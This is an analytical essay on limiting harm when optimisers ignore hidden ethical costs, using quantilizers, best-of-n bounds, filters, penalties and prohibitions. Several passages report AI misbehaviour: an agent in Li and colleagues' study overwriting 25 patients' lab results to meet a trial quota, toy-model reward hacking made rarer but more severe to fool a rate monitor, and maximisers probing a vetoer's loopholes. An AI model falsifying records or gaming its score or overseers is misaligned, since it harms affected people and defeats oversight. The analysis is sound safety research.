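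Suppose an insurer trusts the pricing rules that its actuaries would propose. One proposal in 1,000 is harmful, and the proposals cost an average of 2 pence per policy. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is harmful at most 1% of the time, with an average cost of at most 20 pence. If it picks from the top 1%, the limits are 10% and £2. An ordinary optimiser offers no comparable guarantee, because it always picks the top pricing rule, even one that the actuaries would propose only once in a billion times.

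The guarantee fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of the trusted strategies have a hidden cost of £100 and the other half a hidden benefit of £100, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful half has the higher scores, a quantilizer that picks from the top 50% loses £100 every time. Carey proves that quantilizers have no performance guarantee when hidden effects have no limit in either direction. Imitating the trusted distribution is then the only strategy that has a guarantee.

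Repeated decisions are another weakness, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a human would take each of the three steps in a harmful plan one time in 1,000, and so complete the plan once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% at every step could take each step ten times as often, and would then complete the plan a thousand times as often. If it ranked whole plans instead of single steps, the factor would again be at most ten.

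Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score rewarded the wrong thing. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was scored on leaning forwards, so the ordinary optimiser leaned and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the optimisers in all three games, but they were clearly better than plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game and somewhat worse in the other two. Only the pinball game met the conditions for the guarantee, and quantilizers did worse than imitation there, so a limit on hidden losses doesn't ensure that moving away from human behaviour is worthwhile.

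### Limits for ordinary searches

A search that draws n independent strategies and keeps the best has a similar limit. It can't pick a strategy it didn't draw, and the chance of drawing a given strategy is at most n times its probability in a single draw. The fraction of harmful choices and the average cost therefore rise at most n-fold, as they would for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

This limit is weak for large searches. In the earlier case with Pareto costs, the average cost of all strategies was 0.03, so a search through 10,000 strategies could raise the average to at most 300, and it actually rose to 58.

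*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a tighter limit on how far best-of-n sampling moves from the base model on average. The logarithm of the factor by which each selected answer becomes more likely has an average of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100, this limit is 3.6, which corresponds to a factor of about 37. Because the limit applies to the average, an exceptionally harmful answer could still become 100 times as likely.

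*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies language models whose answers must first pass an imperfect safety filter. It uses the average factor itself, without the logarithm, to bound the unsafe share of the final answers. If 1% of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe and the average factor is 10, at most 31% of the final answers are unsafe. A quantilizer with a q of 10% would have a bound of 10%, because it limits every factor to 10, not just the average.

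Their result concerns a yes-or-no label. The same proof works for the average cost, but the limit then depends on the variance of the costs. If the costs have a fat tail with infinite variance, the proof gives no limit, whereas the quantilizer's guarantee needs only a finite average cost. Neither method removes harmful answers that were already in the trusted distribution.

### An objective that is never far wrong

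Accuracy can limit severity too. If every strategy's score is within ε of its true value, with all costs included, then the strategy with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one available. Its true value is at least its score minus ε, and its score is at least the best strategy's score, which is at least the best strategy's true value minus ε.

If the only error is an omitted cost between zero and c_max, the loss is at most c_max, because every error has the same sign. Carey proves a closely related result, that if no action has a hidden loss above c, the best-scoring action performs at most c below its score. In the first insurer example, the omitted cost was at most £12 and the insurer lost £6.

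The limit on how much worse the result can be doesn't depend on which choices are labelled unethical. If every pricing rule has an omitted cost of between a tenth of a penny and £1, every possible choice is unethical under Beale and colleagues' definition, and p_U is 100%. Yet leaving the cost out can make the result at most £1 worse.

The comparison is always with the best available strategy, which might itself be terrible. The limit also protects people only if their losses count towards the true value. If that value is the insurer's profit, the drivers could lose any amount.

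Errors accumulate when an agent acts in several steps. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that the total loss is at most 2H times the largest error in any one step, where H is the number of steps. An agent whose score is never wrong by more than £1 per step could therefore lose up to £200 over 100 steps.

Requiring the score to be close for every strategy is very demanding, and accuracy on average is not enough. Wachi and colleagues prove this with a model that can give only two answers. Suppose it gives the unsafe one 0.1% of the time, the filter wrongly lets that answer through, and the scoring model overrates it. Because the filter is right about the other 99.9%, its root-mean-square error (an average that gives large errors more weight) is only about 3% of the score an answer needs to pass. Yet a system that draws 3,000 answers and returns the highest-scoring one returns the unsafe answer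 95% of the time. The largest error matters here, and it doesn't shrink when the unsafe answer becomes rarer.

The condition may be out of reach for powerful agents in complicated environments, because in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* an objective needs a great deal of information to avoid catastrophe. If the objective contains less information than that, a capable enough agent would do better to ignore it and follow a policy chosen without it.

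### No violations in 1,000 trials

An owner without such a guarantee may rely on tests instead. If the violation rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. After 100 trials with no violations, rates above about 3% are hard to believe, because they would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. After 1,000 such trials, the limit is about 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 violations in a million decisions.

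The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. A thousand runs of one prompt provide little evidence about other prompts. If the runs tend to succeed or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent runs.

Clean trials provide no evidence about severity. The probability of passing n trials without a violation, (1 − p)^n, depends on the violation rate p but not on the cost of a violation. An agent whose violations cost £1 and one whose violations cost £1 billion are therefore equally likely to pass 1,000 trials if they have the same violation rate. If each violation costs at most £1,000, the limit of 3/n on the violation rate means that the average cost after 1,000 clean trials is at most £3 per decision. If each violation can cost up to £1 billion, the limit on the average cost rises to £3 million per decision.

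## Forbidding unethical strategies or charging for them

Beale and colleagues write that an owner would ideally measure how ethical each strategy is and adjust the objective accordingly. They also suggest redesigning the search so that it explicitly rejects unethical outcomes. Adjusting the objective means charging each strategy for its ethical cost, which requires knowing the amount, while a ban requires knowing only whether the strategy is unethical. The binary model can therefore support a ban but not a sensible charge, because it would charge every unethical strategy the same amount. A graded model supports both, because anyone who knows the amounts can forbid every strategy above a chosen threshold.

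### A filter that catches 99%

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 strategies are unethical, so η is 10%, and a filter removes 99% of them and none of the ethical ones. That leaves 10 unethical strategies among 9,010, and η falls to 0.11%. In the earlier simulation with normal returns, where unethical strategies had a higher average and a wider spread, Υ was about 59. If it stays at 59, the odds of an unethical choice are 59 × 10/9,000, so p_U is still about 6%.

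Υ would in fact fall somewhat, because with fewer unethical strategies in the search the winning score tends to be lower, and unethical strategies have less of an advantage at lower scores. A direct calculation for ten unethical strategies against 9,000 ethical ones gives a p_U of about 3.4%. But if the search starts with a million strategies, the same filter leaves 1,000 unethical strategies against 900,000 ethical ones, and p_U is about 17%. With normal returns, p_U still tends to 100% as the search grows if the filter always misses 1% of unethical strategies, though the search has to be larger to get close.

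These figures assume that the filter misses strategies at random. If a filter with a 99% catch rate misses the ten most profitable unethical strategies, p_U is still 86.8%, the same as with no filter. If it misses the ten least profitable instead, p_U is practically zero. This is a good argument for the advice of Beale and colleagues to inspect the highest-scoring strategies and modify the search to avoid any problems found.

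If returns are normally distributed, an overcautious filter lowers the best ethical return only slightly. Wrongly deleting a random fifth of the 9,000 ethical strategies would lower it by about 0.06 standard deviations on average.

### Strategies just below the line

A filter with a threshold of £5 permits a rule with an ethical cost of £4.99. Since A = B + C, that rule's score includes the hidden £4.99, which is nearly the most that ethical cost can add to any permitted rule's score. If base returns are normal and unrelated to costs, a large enough search will select a rule with an ethical cost close to £5. The filter is still valuable because, if it works, no selected rule has an ethical cost above £5. Moving the threshold towards zero would lower that maximum, but the filter would eventually forbid nearly every pricing rule.

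An agent that can change its surroundings may also get around a ban by altering the facts the ban depends on. In one scenario from Li and colleagues, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 had a laboratory result at or below the cut-off of 10.0. It overwrote the records of 25 others, whose results were all 10.5, and called this a data correction. A ban also has to cover substitutes for the forbidden act. Barrington warns that an AI system forbidden to kill people could make their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

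### A yes-or-no limit on a graded measure

As an example of explicit rejection, Beale and colleagues cite *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019). It proposes that designers build learning algorithms to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the training data, and a(D) is the solution that the algorithm a produces from it. The function g measures undesirable behaviour on a continuous scale, set so that zero is the most the user will accept. The user also chooses δ, the acceptable probability of exceeding that limit, such as 5%. The measure is therefore graded and the limit binary, while the guarantee that a solution stays within the limit is probabilistic.

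The algorithm uses one part of its data to find a promising solution and the other to test whether the solution meets the limit with enough confidence. If the solution fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found". Thomas and colleagues applied this to the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The constrained versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

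The other main test used a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, for whom the algorithms chose how much insulin to inject before meals. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The constrained algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it still found better treatments with one to five months of data.

That result doesn't show that penalties fail in general. The standard algorithm returned whichever treatment had the best estimate, however uncertain, while the constrained one returned a treatment only when the evidence for it was strong. A penalty that grew with the uncertainty might have closed much of the gap. Thomas and colleagues make the more modest point that an algorithm with limited data may return a poor solution, so a penalty in the objective cannot rule out harm. They add that setting a penalty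 takes expertise, because someone has to weigh it against the main goal, whereas a limit is easier for a doctor to state.

If the algorithm exceeds the limit, the guarantee does not restrict by how much. The measure g is usually an average, so its value can be acceptable even when rare, severe harm occurs. The user also has to anticipate the undesirable behaviour.

### Charging an estimated cost

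If the owner subtracts an estimate Ĉ of each strategy's ethical cost, the optimiser maximises

A − Ĉ = B + (C − Ĉ).

This has the same form as A = B + C, but the hidden bonus is now the amount by which the owner has underestimated the cost. The search favours the strategies whose cost the owner has underestimated most.

Suppose 1,000 unethical pricing rules each have an apparent return of £50 and a true cost of £12, so each is worth £38. The owner's cost estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of £3. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be about £2.30, giving that rule a score of £47.70. Because of this error, the owner chooses it over an ethical rule worth £45 and ends up £7 per policy worse off.

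Statisticians know this as the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes it for experiments that compare several treatments. If the experimenter picks the treatment with the highest estimated benefit, that estimate tends to be too high. The proof assumes that every estimate is right on average. The highest estimate is never below the estimate for the option that is truly best, so on average it is at least as high as the best option's true value, which the chosen option's true value can't exceed. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality and credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with the name "optimizer's curse".

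Better models don't remove the bias altogether. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that optimisation can exploit a model's errors even if the model is highly accurate on its training data. Re-estimating the winner's cost from fresh data gives an unbiased estimate, but only after the search has selected the winner. The owner can still reject it, as in the safety test of Thomas and colleagues.

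An imperfect charge is usually better than none. A charge that is right on average removes the higher average score of unethical strategies (Δ), but its errors leave their scores with a wider spread (γ). In the earlier simulation with normal returns, removing Δ = 0.5 while keeping γ = 0.2 lowered p_U from 86.8% to 54.0%. A p_U of 54% is less alarming under a charge, because some unethical strategies may be worth choosing even after the owner has paid their full cost.

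The severity of the chosen strategies depends on the errors in estimating their ethical costs. If these errors are equally large for strategies with low and high ethical costs, and base returns are unrelated to ethical cost, the chosen unethical strategy is on average as severe as unethical strategies generally are. If estimates are typically off by 20%, a £100 cost may be underestimated by £20, but a £1 cost by only 20 pence. The search then favours severe strategies because their costs can be underestimated by the largest amounts.

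### Limiting how often violations happen

An owner could also leave individual strategies alone and limit the rate of violations. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model that suggests how an optimiser might respond. Developers often train a language model to get high scores while limiting how far its behaviour moves from that of the original model, a distance usually measured by KL divergence. In the toy model, training can adjust the true quality of the answers, the frequency of "hacks" (answers whose scores are far too high) and the severity of each hack (how much too high its score is). With the distance capped, training can raise the average score by making hacks more severe while making them rarer or making ordinary answers worse.

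To see why, suppose the original model has a probability q = 1/t² of producing a hack that adds t points to the score, and the trained model has a probability α = 1/t of producing it. The trained model's distance from the original is then α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − q)).

| Points added per hack | Frequency after training | Added to the average score | Distance from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
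| 10 | 10% | 1 | 0.144 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.006 |

The violation rate falls by a factor of 100 from the top row to the bottom one, but the average gain from hacking doesn't change. The model also uses less of its permitted distance, so it can use the rest for more hacking. A monitor that reported only the violation rate would show a large improvement.

Kwa and colleagues expect that, once the average score is large, quality will fall before the hack becomes less frequent. If quality is normally distributed, raising its average by one standard deviation, worth one point, takes a distance of 0.5. With the same distance, the model could instead use the 1,000-point hack in about 5% of answers, which would add about 50 points.

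This argument is informal and depends on hacks with enormous scores being available. Kwa and colleagues looked for such hacks in one scoring model by searching for the text it rated highest. Using the highest-rated text they found in 1% of answers would have moved the model producing them a distance of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03, far too little to justify the move. They also point out that capping the score would prevent the worst outcome, because beyond a certain point more severe hacks would no longer raise it. In their analysis, severity is error in the score, which need not match the harm to anyone.

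Suppose, for example, that a regulator set a rate limit allowing an insurer one unethical pricing rule in every hundred. If more harmful rules brought in more money, the insurer would earn the most by using its allowance on the most harmful rule it could find.

### The case for absolute prohibitions

Barrington argues that AI systems should refuse certain acts however much value they would produce. One reason is that the system may be wrong about the value. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that its designers would want it to kill millions of innocent people, and a 1% chance that it is misaligned in a way that makes it choose to do so anyway. If it chooses to kill them, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 that it is misaligned. The winner's curse supports the same conclusion, because a system that searches through many plans tends to pick ones whose benefits it has overestimated.

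If unethical strategies are penalised rather than banned, a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty. When returns are normally distributed, a fixed penalty can still be almost as effective as a ban. Suppose that, after the penalty, unethical strategies average two standard deviations below ethical ones, but their spread is still 20% wider. By the rough formula from Yano and colleagues, it would take about 5 × 10²¹ draws for them to catch up. When returns are Pareto-like, a fixed penalty makes little difference at the highest returns, and only a ban is reliable.

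Barrington suggests building such a system from two parts, a maximiser that proposes acts and a vetoer that blocks those with an unacceptable risk. The maximiser would learn not to propose acts that the vetoer blocks. It could equally learn which harmful acts the vetoer fails to recognise, and Barrington accepts that systems will have an incentive to look for loopholes.

Critics may object that an agent with absolute prohibitions is irrational. Barrington illustrates the objection with Ronnie, who is aiming a revolver at Amber with exactly one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, pulling the trigger kills Amber but saves many other people. If not, it only frightens her. If a 1% risk of killing is acceptable, Ronnie should pull the trigger. But pulling it would be forbidden if Ronnie knew that the chamber was loaded, and pointless if Ronnie knew that it was empty.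 This breaks the sure-thing principle, under which an act that is right whichever way a question turns out is also right before anyone knows the answer.

Barrington replies that the usual arguments for such principles show only that agents who break them end up with worse outcomes than they could have had. Absolutists already accept that an act can be wrong despite having the best outcome, so this is no objection to their view. The reply seems fair as a defence of the agent's consistency, but it is less reassuring for the people affected by the agent's choices. Ronnie has a reason not to look into the chamber even if looking takes no effort, because if he found it loaded, he would not pull the trigger and the many people would die. An AI system that preferred not to know whether its actions were dangerous would itself be a safety problem, unless it also had a duty to check.

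Li and colleagues also favour prohibitions. They want training to treat ethical, legal and safety requirements as limits on which strategies are available, rather than as penalties to trade off against performance. They found that models often recognised their own misconduct afterwards. GPT-5.5, for instance, judged 14 of its 17 misaligned runs to be unethical. This suggests that being able to recognise a violation isn't enough to prevent one. But Li and colleagues didn't compare models trained with prohibitions to models trained with penalties, so their results can't show that prohibitions would work better.

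### The case for degrees

Peterson, in *Ethics in the Gray Area*, rejects the idea that every act is either right or wrong. On this "gradualist hypothesis", some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. One of the examples compares three ways of distributing well-being:

| Act | Alice | Bob | Possible degree of rightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 50 | 49 | 0.99 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

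A has the highest total and C is perfectly equal. B is close to the best in both respects, so it is almost entirely right. A filter that rejected every act that fell short on either total or equality would reject all three, including B.

A graded model of cost does not need a claim as strong as gradualism. As Peterson points out, someone can hold that murder is more wrong than speeding and still believe that every act is simply right or wrong. Degrees of rightness would also make poor charges because they leave out how much is at stake, which an owner needs to know to subtract a cost from a profit. For example, A and C both get 0.5, although A produces 100 units of well-being and C produces none.

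The practical case for degrees is strongest when every option carries some ethical cost. "No solution found" is a good answer if the present insulin treatment is tolerable, but it doesn't help a hospital that has more patients than beds and must turn somebody away. Barrington's own rule relies on degrees in such cases. Suppose two acts both carry a forbidden risk of killing, one risk is very slightly higher, and the riskier act would also cure billions of headaches. Under a rule that always minimised the risk, curing the headaches could never affect the choice. Barrington's rule rounds the risks, which usually makes them equal, so the choice then depends on the headaches.

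### When the law sets a price

Lawmakers also choose between forbidding conduct and charging for it. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, defines a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden and a price as a payment for doing what is permitted. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a short note in the magazine *Regulation*, summarises the argument. Under a sanction, cost jumps at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct, whereas under a price it rises gradually with the amount of the conduct.

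People therefore respond differently to sanctions and prices. Most sanctions are more than large enough to deter, so increasing them somewhat changes little, but changing what is forbidden alters what many people do. A small increase in a price makes some people stop, because many are already close to the point where the activity is no longer worthwhile.

The choice between a sanction and a price depends largely on what officials can find out. Cooter recommends a sanction when they know how much of an activity is best but can't measure the harm in each case, and a price when they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best. Negligence law works like a sanction, because someone who takes enough care owes nothing. Strict liability works like a price, because whoever causes the harm pays for it however careful they were. Cooter also thinks some misbehaviour should be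 forbidden however much someone would pay to do it.

An optimiser that counts only money treats every fine as a price. If discrimination appears to earn £40 per policy and the expected fine is £30, the optimiser will favour discrimination. The fine will reliably deter it only if the expected fine exceeds any gain the search could find. Otherwise, the owner must remove the strategy from the search.

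### A hard limit with a price below it

A mixed design forbids strategies that might do grave harm and charges for the ethical cost of the rest. In this invented example, the figures are in pounds per policy and costs include harm to customers. The owner forbids any rule whose highest plausible cost is above £25.

| What the rule uses | Apparent return | Estimated cost | Highest plausible cost | Return minus estimated cost |
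|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Email provider | 58 | 3 | 8 | 55 |
| First name | 60 | 12 | 20 | 48 |
| Leaked medical records | 90 | 20 | 400 | 70 |

With a charge alone, the search picks the medical records, because the £20 charge is much smaller than the £90 gain. With the limit alone, it picks first names, the most profitable rule still permitted. A ban on every rule with any cost leaves only mileage. With both the limit and the charge, the search picks the email rule, which is worth £5 more than mileage after subtracting its estimated cost.

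The limit also makes errors in the charge less dangerous. If the limit works, the owner can't underestimate the cost of any permitted rule by more than £25. The charge removes most of the reward for staying just below the limit. The constrained insulin algorithm was close to this design, since it was much the same as the standard algorithm, which penalised low blood sugar, but with a constraint added.

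The charge should use the best estimate of the cost, because charging the highest plausible amount would eliminate many worthwhile strategies. The limit should instead use a cautious upper estimate, because a single underestimate could let through the medical records.

Cooter's test suggests roughly when to forbid a strategy and when to charge for it. For grave harms, officials often know that the right amount is close to none, but can't say in advance how much harm a particular case will do, which favours a ban. An overcharge of a few pounds is easy to measure, but nobody knows exactly how much price variation is best, which favours a charge.
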